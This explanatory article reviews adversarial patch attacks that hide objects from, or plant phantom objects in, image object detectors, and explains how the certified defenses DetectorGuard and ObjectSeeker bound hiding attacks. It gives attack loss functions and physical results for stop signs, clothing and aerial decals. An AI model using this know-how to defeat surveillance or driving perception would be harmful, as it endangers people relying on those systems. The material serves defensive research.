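# Hiding attacks and phantom-object attacks: what certified patch defenses for object detectors guarantee

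## What does it mean to hide an object from a detector, or to make it report one that is not there?

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a rectangle around it and a class label such as "car" or "person". Self-driving cars and video surveillance systems rely on such models. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image whose pixels an attacker controls, usually a printed sheet or sticker. A pattern computed for the patch can change the list that the detector returns. In a hiding attack, the patch makes the detector miss a real object. In a phantom-object attack, it makes the detector report an object that is not there. Hiding attacks are also called vanishing or false-negative attacks, and phantom-object attacks are also called appearing, creation, fabrication or false-positive attacks.

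Most defenses against patches are heuristic, meaning that they work against the attacks their designers tried but may fail against new ones. A certified defense comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can cause a stated failure. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first such proof for object detectors facing patch hiding attacks. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) later used a different design to certify roughly two to six times as many objects. Both proofs cover only hiding attacks, not attacks that make a detector report an object that is not there.

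### Boxes and errors

Each box that a detector outputs has four coordinates that define a rectangle in the image, a class label, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and the detector returns only the boxes that score above it.

To grade the output, an evaluator compares it with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. A detected box almost never coincides with the true one to the pixel, so the comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

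IoU(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b|

Suppose the true box around a truck is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, an area of 5,000 pixels. A detected box of the same size, shifted 20 pixels to the right, shares 4,000 pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000/6,000, or about 0.67. If the shift is 40 pixels, the shared area is 3,000, the union is 7,000 and the IoU is about 0.43. Xiang and Mittal, like most evaluators, use a threshold of 0.5, so only the first box counts as a detection of the truck.

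A box with the right label and enough overlap is a true positive (TP). Every other detected box is a false positive (FP), and every real object without a true positive is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. In a photograph of a yard with four cars and a truck, a detector might find the truck and three of the cars, miss the fourth car, and put a box labeled "car" around a dumpster. That makes four true positives, one false positive and one false negative, so precision and recall are both 4/5.

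Lowering the confidence threshold lets more boxes through, which tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Researchers therefore often report average precision (AP), the mean of the precision values at different recall levels as the threshold varies. Either kind of error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. As Xiang and Mittal point out, a detector that returned every possible box would miss nothing, but nearly all of its boxes would be wrong. A proof that a detector will not miss objects is therefore of little use unless the detector also stays precise. The two papers address this by measuring AP on clean images, where their defenses lower it by about one percentage point. Neither proves a bound on precision when a patch is in the image.

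### Four ways to change the list

Someone now places a patch in the yard. The table gives the counts for each kind of change the patch could cause, with each change applied separately to the clean result.

| Effect of the patch | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Removes the box around one car | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
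| Adds a box on empty ground | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Relabels the truck as a car | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Moves or resizes a box until its IoU falls below 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Hiding adds a false negative and a phantom adds a false positive. Precision also falls slightly in the hiding row, but only because fewer correct boxes remain to offset the false positive on the dumpster. A wrong label or a displaced box raises both counts, since the detector has reported an incorrect detection and no correct box remains for the real vehicle. *TOG* (2020), which introduced a family of image-perturbation attacks, describes mislabeling as a camouflaged attack that keeps the original boxes and lowers precision. By the counting rule above, it lowers recall just as much. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) ties miscategorization to both error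 rates, fabrication to false positives and vanishing to false negatives.

Definitions vary somewhat. The vanishing attack in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) blanks the detector's whole output, whereas the patch defenses deal with one victim object at a time. Displaced boxes get less attention than the other three effects, though *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) lists failed localization as an attack goal beside vanishing and mislabeling. Displaced boxes matter here because the certified defenses use a more lenient standard than IoU for attacked images, requiring only that a box cover part of the true object. A box shifted halfway off the truck is an error in the table but would not count as a successful hiding attack against either defense.

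### What the attacker may do

A proof about every possible patch needs an exact description of what a patch is. Let x be the clean image and r the region that the patch occupies. The attacked image x′ satisfies

x′(p) = x(p) for every pixel p outside r,

x′(p) = any value at all for every pixel p inside r.

R is the set of regions that the attacker may choose from, and A(x) is the set of all images x′ that some region in R and some pattern can produce from x. R determines the threat model, meaning the number, shape, size and position of the patches. Both papers concentrate on one patch in one still image. Xiang and Mittal evaluate a 32-by-32-pixel square in a 416-by-416-pixel image. The square covers 0.6% of the pixels and can be placed in about 148,000 positions. In ordinary 8-bit color, each position allows about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ different patterns. Xiang and colleagues allow a slightly larger square,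 1% of the image.

No printer could produce many of those patterns, and no real lighting would reproduce them faithfully. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out such constraints makes their certification overly conservative against physical attacks. The size of the patch does need a limit, because neither a person nor a machine can detect an object that a patch covers completely. This is a practical problem with the standard test sets, where Xiang and Mittal found that a 32-by-32 patch is larger than 15.2% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 44.5% of those in MS COCO, two widely used collections of annotated photographs.

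A patch's position matters as much as its size. Both papers sort patches into far-patch, close-patch and over-patch cases, according to whether the patch lies away from the victim object, near it or on top of it. The far case is a real threat, since earlier attacks had succeeded from a distance. The papers define the cases differently. Xiang and Mittal require an over-patch to lie entirely on the object, whereas Xiang and colleagues count any patch with at least one pixel inside the object's box. The latter also define a far-patch as one separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's height and width. Xiang and colleagues found that certified robustness against patches anywhere in the image was identical to that against over-patches alone, which makes the over-patch the worst case for the defender.

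### Surviving tests and having a proof

Researchers judge empirical defenses by how well they withstand attacks that someone has run, and by that measure the certified defenses look mediocre. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine empirical defenses with two certified ones, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, on pictures of people. With one patch from a published attack called T-SEA and YOLOv3 as the detector, AP was 32.2 with no defense, 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 69.2 with ObjectSeeker. Two of the empirical defenses, PAD and NutNet, reached 86.6 and 87.4.

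Some defenses fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defense and computes a patch against it. In the same benchmark, adaptive attacks easily defeated SAC, which locates patches with a segmentation model and removes them. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, so an attacker can get past it by penalizing roughness while computing the patch. PAD largely withstood adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large, complex segmentation model, which makes it hard to compute the gradients that guide such attacks. That difficulty does not rule out a better attack.

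A certificate rules out a successful attack within its threat model. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) write that, for a certified image, certified detection catches every harmful patched version, including those nobody has thought of. If the proof assumed one patch covering 1% of the image and the attacker uses two, or a larger one, the defense may still work, but the proof no longer applies. Xiang and colleagues add that nobody can certify robustness against an attacker of unknown capability. ObjectSeeker runs without knowing the patch's size or shape, but each certificate for it has to specify both.

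A certificate also has to specify what the attacker cannot cause, and this differs between hiding and phantom-object attacks. Image classifiers are a simpler case because they give a whole image a single label. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of certificate for them. Certified detection guarantees that the system raises a warning whenever an image x′ in A(x) receives a different label from x. Certified recovery guarantees that every x′ in A(x) receives the same label as x, which a proof of certified detection does not establish.

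A detector returns a whole list, so there are many more outcomes that one might want to fix. DetectorGuard's certificate says of one real object that, for every x′ in A(x), the system either detects at least part of the object or raises an alert. ObjectSeeker's does without the alert:

for every x′ in A(x), there is a box in the output that has the right label and covers part of the object.

This hiding guarantee requires only that the output contain at least one good box, so an output with that box and twenty phantoms satisfies it. A guarantee against phantoms would have to constrain every box in the output, or at least every box of some stated kind, and proving that a good box is present does not do that.

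### Certified recall

A certificate covers one object in one image. To describe a defense as a whole, both papers report certified recall, the share of real objects in a test set that have a hiding guarantee under a given threat model. If the procedure proves the guarantee for two of the five vehicles in the yard against any far-patch of 1% of the image, certified recall for that image and that attacker is 2/5. The procedure failed to rule out an attack on the other three vehicles, but they may still be hard to hide.

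Certified recall depends on how well the detector does without an attacker, because a defense can't certify an object that the detector misses in the clean image. The papers therefore report certified recall at a fixed clean recall. With YOLOv4 as the underlying detector and a clean recall of 0.8 on PASCAL VOC, DetectorGuard certified 24.6% of objects against far-patches, 18.6% against close-patches and 7.5% against over-patches.

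Under DetectorGuard, these percentages can include vehicles for which the operator gets a warning but no box, because an alert satisfies the certificate. The certification procedure also needs the true boxes as input, and these exist for a test set but not for a live camera. An operator can therefore run the defense on a new scene but can't tell which objects in it have the guarantee.

### Why the proofs started with hiding

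Xiang and Mittal call hiding the most fundamental attack on detectors because it defeats the first step of detection. We can think of detection as finding a box around the object and then deciding what the object is. If a patch prevents the first step, the system has nothing to classify. If only the label is wrong, the system can correct it by passing the contents of the box to a separate image classifier, and certified defenses for image classifiers already existed in 2021.

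In the paper's example, an autonomous car that fails to detect an oncoming vehicle may crash, but it can still stop if it detects the vehicle and mistakes it for a pedestrian. Where the label itself matters, as with traffic signs, the defense uses the second classifier.

The driving example is a strong argument for securing the first step before the second. It gives a reason to treat a missed object as worse than a wrong label on a real one, but it is less relevant to a box with nothing real inside it. Xiang and Mittal treat such a box as another kind of wrong label, where the right answer is "background", and propose the same second classifier as a filter, but they don't prove that it works. The example is also persuasive partly because braking is a tolerable response to almost anything ahead of a car. A military system may instead fire on whatever its detector marks, and the driving example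 doesn't show whether a missed object is still the worse error there.

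## How do the two attacks work, and how well have they worked in tests?

A detector scores many more boxes than it returns. YOLOv2, a common target of early attacks, divides an image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. For each box, it estimates the probability that the box contains any object (the objectness) and the probability of each class. It discards a box if the product of its objectness and its highest class probability is below a threshold. Several boxes usually remain around the same object, so a last step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes those that overlap it heavily. Hiding and phantom-object attacks both change the scores used in this filtering.

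### What each attack optimizes

In most published attacks, the attacker has a full copy of the detector. A program puts the patch into many images, runs the detector on them and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants. It then adjusts the patch's pixels to lower the loss, leaving the detector unchanged, and repeats the process. Varying the background, size, angle and brightness from image to image makes the patch more likely to work when printed and placed in a real scene.

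Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, gave a loss for each kind of attack. To hide a stop sign, they minimized

L_hide = max over all boxes b of P(b, stop sign),

where P(b, stop sign) is the score for "stop sign" in box b. Once the highest of the 1,805 scores is below the threshold, all the others are too, and the output contains no stop sign.

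For a phantom, one box is enough. Eykholt and colleagues first raised the objectness of a box to 0.2 and then raised the probability of "stop sign" in it. Their detector kept any box that scored above 0.1, so a class probability above 0.5 completed the attack. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, combined the two steps into one loss for the grid cell where the patch lies:

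L_phantom = (1 − C) + β Σⱼ |pⱼ − yⱼ|²

C is the objectness of the box at that cell, pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j, yⱼ is the attacker's target value for pⱼ, and β weights the second term. The loss is lowest when the detector detects the patch, with full confidence, as an object of the chosen class.

An attack meant to hide an object can also change its label. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to hide people by lowering either the objectness score, the probability of "person", or the product of the two. One patch made to lower the product came to resemble a teddy bear, and "teddy bear" seemed to overpower "person" in the output. Lowering objectness alone avoided this problem and hid people best.

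### How a patch affects places it does not cover

YOLO detectors are convolutional networks, in which each layer computes each value from a small neighborhood of values in the previous layer. The pixels that a value depends on are its receptive field, and a patch anywhere inside it can change the value. After one layer with a 3-by-3 neighborhood, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels, and after two such layers it is 5 by 5. The network also shrinks the image. YOLOv2's final grid is 32 times coarser than its input, so each 3-by-3 layer at that stage widens the receptive field by 64 pixels. After several of these layers, a single value can depend on most of a 416-by-416-pixel image.

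Detectors do use this surrounding information. Zhao and colleagues put adversarial stickers on a stop sign and filmed it outdoors with and without its pole, which had no stickers. YOLOv3 missed the sign in 53% of frames with the pole and 76.6% without it.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, used the same dependence to suppress objects that the patch did not touch. They placed one patch at random positions in photographs from MS COCO and chose its pixels to maximize YOLOv3's error on all the true boxes. Mean average precision (mAP, the AP averaged over classes) fell from 55.4 to 13.8, and the high-scoring candidate boxes clustered on the patch instead of the real objects. They compared this with DPatch, an earlier attack whose loss treats the patch as the object to find. When they restricted DPatch to valid colors, mAP fell only to 39.6. The detector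 often reported the DPatch patch with high confidence but still found the other objects, so the result was closer to a phantom-object attack than a hiding attack.

The patch in these tests was 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image, or about 4% to 8% of the area. That is several times the 0.6% or 1% used in the main tests of DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Some of the random positions must also have covered objects, so distant patches don't account for all of the fall to 13.8. Lee and Kolter then printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam. It suppressed detections without touching the objects, but it affected objects farther away less and failed on those the detector was most confident about.

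### Early hiding attacks

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, on altered stop signs that had fooled an image classifier. Both detectors still found the signs. A year later, Eykholt and colleagues designed patterns to fool a detector rather than a classifier, and filmed the signs while approaching from 30 feet. YOLOv2 missed a sign covered by an adversarial poster in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. With two stickers instead of the poster, it missed the sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors.

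People are harder to hide than stop signs because they vary more in appearance. Thys and colleagues digitally inserted a patch, about 40 cm square at real scale, into photographs of pedestrians. At a fixed threshold, YOLOv2's recall was 26.46% with their best patch and 87.14% with a patch of random noise. They report 100% recall for unaltered images because they used the detector's own output as the true boxes. They also filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it generally worked well, but gave no success rate.

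The patch did much worse as clothing. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed the same kind of patch on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. It hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 18% of frames. They then recorded how a checkerboard on a shirt wrinkles as the wearer moves, and included those distortions when optimizing their own patch. The resulting shirt hid the wearer in 74% of frames in simulation and 57% in real video. It worked well up to about 4 m from the camera and within 20 degrees of straight on. Beyond 7 m, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly.

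Later designs covered more of the body. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeating pattern for whole garments, designed so that a camera would see part of it from any side. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reported success rates of up to 100% for people standing still and 77% for people moving, again against YOLOv2.

### Hiding attacks in 2025 and 2026

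Recent tests show that hiding attacks still work at short range. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test on a pedestrian with an A4 sheet on the chest, filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the person with confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank and failed completely when it carried the patch, which shows that the pattern mattered and not just the paper.

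In a physical test by Zheng and colleagues, AP rose from 60% at the closest range to 85% at 9 m, so the printed patch lost much of its effect over that distance. Printed patches can also be weak at close range. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes patches computed digitally with DPatch against YOLOv3, then printed and placed beside five household and street objects. With the camera half a meter away, average confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.88, which would rarely change what a detector reports.

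An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use must rely on transfer, where a patch made for one model also works on another. *AdvSerial* (2026) measured transfer between roadside pedestrian detectors. A patch made for YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87.05% of cases, but patches made for YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 3.81% to 29.90%. Patches made for D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, worked on YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patches made for YOLO models worked on D-DETR 16% to 62% of the time. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) found that camouflage patterns lowered AP for people by an average of 37% across several YOLO models. Much of this recent work tested detectors that were already several years old, so it is weaker evidence about the newest ones.

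Attacks have been harder against detectors that view scenes from above. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports a test with a patch 4 feet square on the roof of a Jeep, filmed from a drone. Such patches had caused many false detections and suppressed detections of real objects nearby in digital images, but the physical patch did not work as intended in any frame of the drone footage.

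Woo and Lee (2026) had more success in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. In digital tests, strips on the ground around a car worked best and reduced the average objectness by up to 85.51%. In physical tests, however, a patch on the car's roof worked better, which Woo and Lee attribute to its more consistent visibility.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used only colors that their printer could reproduce and compared each pattern with a control of the same size. Much of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof, and the optimized pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points on any of the four detectors. Printed decals had no detectable effect, but the test was too small to rule out a true success rate of up to 13.3%, a range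 that includes the 12.1% found in simulation. In other studies without such a control, some of the misses attributed to the pattern may therefore have happened with a plain sheet too.

### Phantom-object attacks

Eykholt and colleagues also tested phantom-object attacks, but spent much less time on them. They put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed from within 10 feet. YOLOv2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The phantom-object attack was more sensitive than the hiding attack to the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement.

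Zhao and colleagues extended the attack with a 60 cm square poster. A distant poster occupies few pixels, so they optimized the whole surface to work from far away and the center to work from nearby. On a cloudy day, YOLOv3 reported a nonexistent stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 m, at every angle up to 60 degrees. From straight ahead, the rate stayed above 80% out to 25 m. On a sunny day, the rate fell quickly beyond 15 m because of reflections.

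A phantom does not require an optimized pattern. *Ghost Attack* (2026) recounts how Nassi and colleagues projected pictures of pedestrians and road signs into the path of cars with driver-assistance systems, which could mistake the flat images for real obstacles. *bAdvertisement* (2022) proposes hiding a road sign in a printed advertisement, so that the attacker need not be present with a projector. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) applies the idea to lane markings and notes that such attacks exploit a model's intended behavior. A detector that reports a pedestrian when shown a realistic picture of one has recognized the pattern correctly, and the same difficulty arises with decoys.

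An attacker can also try to produce a flood of boxes instead of one convincing phantom. Non-maximum suppression normally limits the number of boxes, but it only removes those that overlap heavily, so many small boxes spread over an area can survive it. Xiang and Mittal cite an attack called Daedalus that targets this step. Patches designed for other purposes can also cause many false detections. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes, notes that some patches produced many small, overlapping detections. The digital patches in the 2022 overhead study also produced many false detections, including some in the background. Eykholt and colleagues suggest using phantoms for denial of service, where false reports make a system useless or take up the time of people who check its output. These observations don't establish how reliably a printed patch can flood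 a detector.

### Comparing the two attacks

A phantom attack has to lift only one box above the threshold, while a hiding attack has to push every box on the object below it. This suggests that phantom attacks should be easier, but the two studies that measured both attacks disagree. In Eykholt and colleagues' tests, hiding was more reliable and worked from farther away, though they had put more effort into it. Zhao and colleagues developed both attacks in detail and filmed them from a moving car. The first four rows of the table give the share of frames in which each attack fooled YOLOv3, and the last row gives the result for their outdoor videos on Mask R-CNN.

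| Test by Zhao and colleagues | Hiding | Phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, 6 km/h | 75% | 63% |
| Straight road, 30 km/h | 72% | 76% |
| Turning at a crossroads, 6 km/h | 64% | 81% |
| Turning at a crossroads, 30 km/h | 60% | 78% |
| Transfer to Mask R-CNN, outdoors | 9% | 56.2% |

Distance and angle had opposite effects on the two attacks. Hiding succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 m but only 70% at 10 to 15 m, and it worked better at 60 degrees than from straight ahead. The phantom poster worked best up close and at narrow angles. Zhao and colleagues explain that a detector recognizes a real sign more easily as it approaches, which makes hiding harder, while the features that create a phantom need to be clearly visible. Unlike the stop-sign attack, the adversarial T-shirt stopped working at a distance. This may be because a person 7 m away is still easy to detect when the pattern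 isn't visible, whereas a stop sign at 25 m is already small.

The transfer results also depend on which detector the pattern was made for and whether the test was indoors or outdoors. Hiding patterns made for YOLOv3 transferred poorly outdoors but mostly succeeded in over 50% of frames indoors. Those made for Faster R-CNN reached 58% to 78% outdoors, better than the phantom poster. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is especially sensitive to stop signs, which would make a false one easy to create and a real one hard to hide. If so, the large gap in the last row of the table may not extend to other objects.

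Zheng and colleagues rebuilt the phantom attack to make YOLOv2 detect a "person", then inserted the patch into images without people. They scored the attack by AP for "person", so higher values mean greater success. The score was 35.43 on YOLOv2, 23.36 on YOLOv3, 10.59 on Faster R-CNN and only 1.78 on Mask R-CNN, the model to which the stop-sign phantom had transferred best. Two of the empirical defenses, PAD and NutNet, reduced the score to zero on all six detectors tested, but Zheng and colleagues did not report an adaptive phantom attack against them.

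Neither attack was consistently easier in these tests, and there is much less evidence on phantom attacks. Zheng and colleagues note that most defense research considers only hiding attacks, and one of the 94 patches in their own benchmark reproduces Zhao and colleagues' phantom attack. Both direct comparisons of the two attacks used stop signs seen from the ground. The 2026 studies of vehicles seen from above, by Woo and Lee and by Shrestha and colleagues, tested only hiding attacks. The patch on the Jeep in 2022 was also meant to cause false detections, but it caused none.

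## How does DetectorGuard guarantee that a hidden object is found or an alert is raised?

The certified image classifiers available by 2021 limited how much of an image each score could depend on, so a small patch could not change all the scores. But they did not locate objects, and the best lost more than 20% in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test. Xiang and Mittal therefore kept the ordinary detector and used a robust classifier to check it. DetectorGuard runs both on the same image and raises an alert if the classifier finds an object where the detector has no box. Otherwise, it returns the detector's boxes unchanged.

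### The three modules

The base detector can be any ordinary object detector. Xiang and Mittal used YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN without adding any protection against patches.

The objectness predictor makes a coarse map of where objects are, without class labels. Its network, BagNet-33, turns a 416-by-416-pixel image into a 48-by-48 grid of features, each computed from a 33-by-33-pixel square. Each feature has a score for every object class and one for "background". The predictor slides an 8-by-8 window across the grid, combines the scores inside it into one total per class, and adds those totals to every cell in the window. A cell away from the edges lies in 64 windows, so its sum for each class includes 64 totals. The predictor sets a cell to 1 if its highest sum for any object class exceeds 64T, where T is a threshold, and to 0 otherwise. T was 32 for PASCAL VOC, so a cell away from the edges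 became 1 if its 64 totals for some object class averaged more than 32.

The objectness explainer sets all the ones in this map that fall inside the base detector's boxes to zero, because the boxes account for them. It then searches the remaining ones for clusters with the DBSCAN algorithm. By default, a cluster needs a cell with at least 24 ones within 3 cells of it. Only 29 cells are that close to any given cell, counting the cell itself, so a cluster has to contain an almost solid blob about seven cells across, and a few scattered ones don't cause an alert.

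| Outcome | Base detector | Objectness map | DetectorGuard returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | A box | Ones inside the box | The box and its label |
| Malicious mismatch | No box | A cluster of ones | An alert, and no boxes for the whole image |
| Benign mismatch | A box | No ones inside the box | The box and its label |

DetectorGuard needs the benign-mismatch rule because its robust classifier often misses real objects. If it raised an alert or deleted the box every time that happened, it would be useless on clean images. The rule also lets through a phantom box where the classifier finds no object.

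This arrangement tolerates most of the classifier's mistakes. Confusing a bicycle with a motorbike has no effect, because the map discards labels. Mistaking an object for background doesn't change the output on a clean image either, as long as the base detector finds the object. Mistaking background for an object can cause a false alert, but the threshold and the clustering step filter out most such cases. Xiang and Mittal could therefore tune the predictor to report few false objects, even though it would miss many real ones. Those misses lower the certified recall, because the proof depends on the predictor finding the object.

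### How many features a patch can corrupt

*PatchGuard* (2020), an earlier certified defense for image classifiers, identifies large receptive fields as a main source of vulnerability to patches. In the network ResNet-50, one feature can depend on a square 483 pixels wide, wider than the image here. BagNet has a similar design but uses single positions instead of 3-by-3 neighborhoods in many layers, which keeps the receptive field 33 pixels wide.

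Let p be the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field and s the stride, the distance in pixels between neighboring receptive fields. Along each side, the number of features that the patch can affect is at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A stretch of r pixels can overlap a patch of p pixels in p + r − 1 different positions, and the network uses only one position in every s. For a 32-pixel patch, a receptive field of 33 and a stride of 8, the bound is (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8.

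Suppose the patch covers pixel columns 100 to 131 and feature i depends on columns 8i to 8i + 32. Feature 8 depends on no column past 96, and feature 17 depends on none before 136, so the patch can affect only the eight features from 9 to 16. In two dimensions, it can corrupt at most 8 × 8 = 64 of the 2,304 features, or less than 3%.

### Why the scores are clipped at zero

Limiting the number of corrupted features isn't enough if one of them can take any value. Suppose a window's total for "car" is the sum of 64 scores of 1 each. An attacker who could lower a single score to −1,000 would reduce the total from 64 to −937.

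DetectorGuard prevents this by clipping negative local scores to zero before combining all the scores. An attacker trying to hide the car can then at most reduce the corrupted scores to zero. If the patch affects 24 of the 64 features, the total can fall from 64 to 40, but no lower. Scores have no upper limit, so a patch can still raise them and cause an alert, but this doesn't help the attacker hide anything.

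The corrupted features can also affect every window that includes them. A block of 8 by 8 corrupted features overlaps up to 225 of the 1,681 window positions, though most of those windows still contain some features that the patch can't affect. A larger window gives the classifier more of the object but lets a patch reach more windows. Xiang and Mittal found that certified recall fell as the window grew, while performance on clean images improved.

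Clipping is one of several ways to limit a patch's effect. Xiang and Mittal also tried the masking method from *PatchGuard*, which detects and removes suspicious features. Masking gave a looser lower bound than clipping and certified fewer objects, especially when the patch was on the object (an over-patch). On PASCAL VOC, certified recall against over-patches was 4.7% with masking and 8.3% with clipping.

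### The proof

With clipping, the worst pattern at each position sets every score that the patch can affect to zero, so individual patterns don't need to be tested. Patches at many pixel positions affect the same features, which reduces the 148,000 possible patch positions to about 1,600 on the feature grid.

The certification procedure takes a clean image, the true box around one object and the set of patch positions that the attacker may use. It works as follows:

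1. Run DetectorGuard on the clean image. If it does not detect the object correctly, the object gets no certificate.
2. Choose a patch position and set the scores of all the features it can affect to zero.
3. Slide the window over the grid again and rebuild the objectness map from the remaining scores. This is the worst-case map for that position.
4. Look for a cluster of ones in the part of the map inside the object's box. If there is none, the object gets no certificate.
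5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every position. The object gets a certificate only if a cluster survives each time.

This is sufficient because clipping keeps every corrupted score at zero or above, so every window total in an attacked image is at least as high as in the worst-case calculation. Every cell that is 1 in the worst-case map is therefore also 1 in the attacked image's map. That map may contain additional ones, but they can't break up a cluster. The predictor therefore reports a cluster inside the object's box whatever the attacker prints on the patch.

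The proof holds even if the attacker completely controls the base detector. If the detector returns no box over the cluster, the explainer finds the cluster and raises an alert. To prevent the alert, the attacker has to make the detector return one or more boxes that cover enough of the cluster to break it up, which means it has detected part of the object.

By the theorem, if the procedure certifies an object for a set of patch positions, DetectorGuard will detect part of the object or raise an alert under any hiding attack at one of those positions. This holds even if the attacker knows the models, the settings and the defense itself.

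Detecting only part of an object is a weak requirement. The explainer ignores labels when it compares boxes with the map, so a box labeled "dog" can account for the objectness of a car. Xiang and colleagues point out that DetectorGuard does not guarantee the label, and that its standard counts an object as detected even if the box covers only a tiny part of it. Xiang and Mittal defend the standard by arguing that a patch may cover most of an object and leave little to recognize, and that an autonomous car can make the right decision after detecting only part of a pedestrian. Lowering T would put more ones on the map, so an attacker would need a larger box to avoid the alert, but it would also cause more false alerts.

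The alert is also less informative than a detection. It applies to the whole image, so the operator loses the boxes around every other object too. In Xiang and Mittal's example, an autonomous car responds to an alert by handing control back to the driver. A system with no one to take over would need another safe response for this half of the guarantee to be much use.

### Results in 2021

Xiang and Mittal tested DetectorGuard on PASCAL VOC, MS COCO and KITTI, a set of road scenes recorded for autonomous driving research. They resized the images to 416 by 416 pixels for the first two datasets and 224 by 740 for KITTI, and allowed one 32-by-32-pixel patch anywhere in the image. Checking every patch position is slow, so they measured certified recall on only 500 images from each dataset. The table gives the results with YOLOv4 as the base detector.

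| | PASCAL VOC | MS COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified recall, far-patch | 24.6% | 10.1% | 30.6% |
| Certified recall, close-patch | 18.6% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Certified recall, over-patch | 7.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Clean recall for these figures | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Clean AP without DetectorGuard | 92.9% | 73.6% | 93.1% |
| Clean AP with DetectorGuard | 92.4% | 73.4% | 92.4% |
| Clean images with a false alert | 4.0% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

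DetectorGuard lowered AP by less than one percentage point on all three datasets. This loss includes the effect of false alerts, because Xiang and Mittal counted every object in a falsely flagged image as missed. The defense also adds little delay when the base detector and the objectness predictor run on separate graphics processors. In that setup, YOLOv4's time per image on PASCAL VOC rose from 54.0 to 54.2 milliseconds. On a single processor, the time roughly doubled.

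A false alert rate of 4% can still be a burden in continuous use. A system that checked one image per second would raise about 144 false alerts an hour. Xiang and Mittal attribute false alerts mainly to background that the classifier mistakes for an object, but the base detector matters too. When they replaced YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that finds every object in a clean image, the rate on PASCAL VOC fell from 4.0% to 0.9%. Most of the alerts with YOLOv4 therefore seem to involve real objects that it missed or boxed badly, which an operator might want to know about even when there is no attack. Raising the detector's confidence threshold leaves more objects without boxes, which increases the number of alerts.

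Xiang and colleagues later ran the published DetectorGuard code with two newer base detectors and a patch covering 1% of the image. On PASCAL VOC, the false alert rates were 5.2% and 3.6%, so better detectors had not solved the problem of false alerts. Certified recall against far-patches was 32.7% and 31.2%, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the two papers define the patch positions differently.

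### Why most objects have no certificate

Certified recall is low even with a perfect base detector. Against far-patches on PASCAL VOC, it was 28.6% with the hypothetical perfect detector, only four percentage points higher than with YOLOv4.

The objectness predictor is the main limit, as the far-patch result shows most clearly. Xiang and Mittal count a patch as far only if it is at least 8 cells from the object on the feature grid. The window is 8 cells wide, so no window can contain features from both the patch and the object. A far-patch therefore can't lower the objectness inside the object's box, and the worst-case map there is the same as the clean one. The 28.6% certified recall is thus roughly the share of objects for which the predictor finds a cluster without any attack. The other 71% would fail certification even with no patch. In a smaller test on 50 images, certified recall against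 far-patches was 27.3% with either one patch or two.

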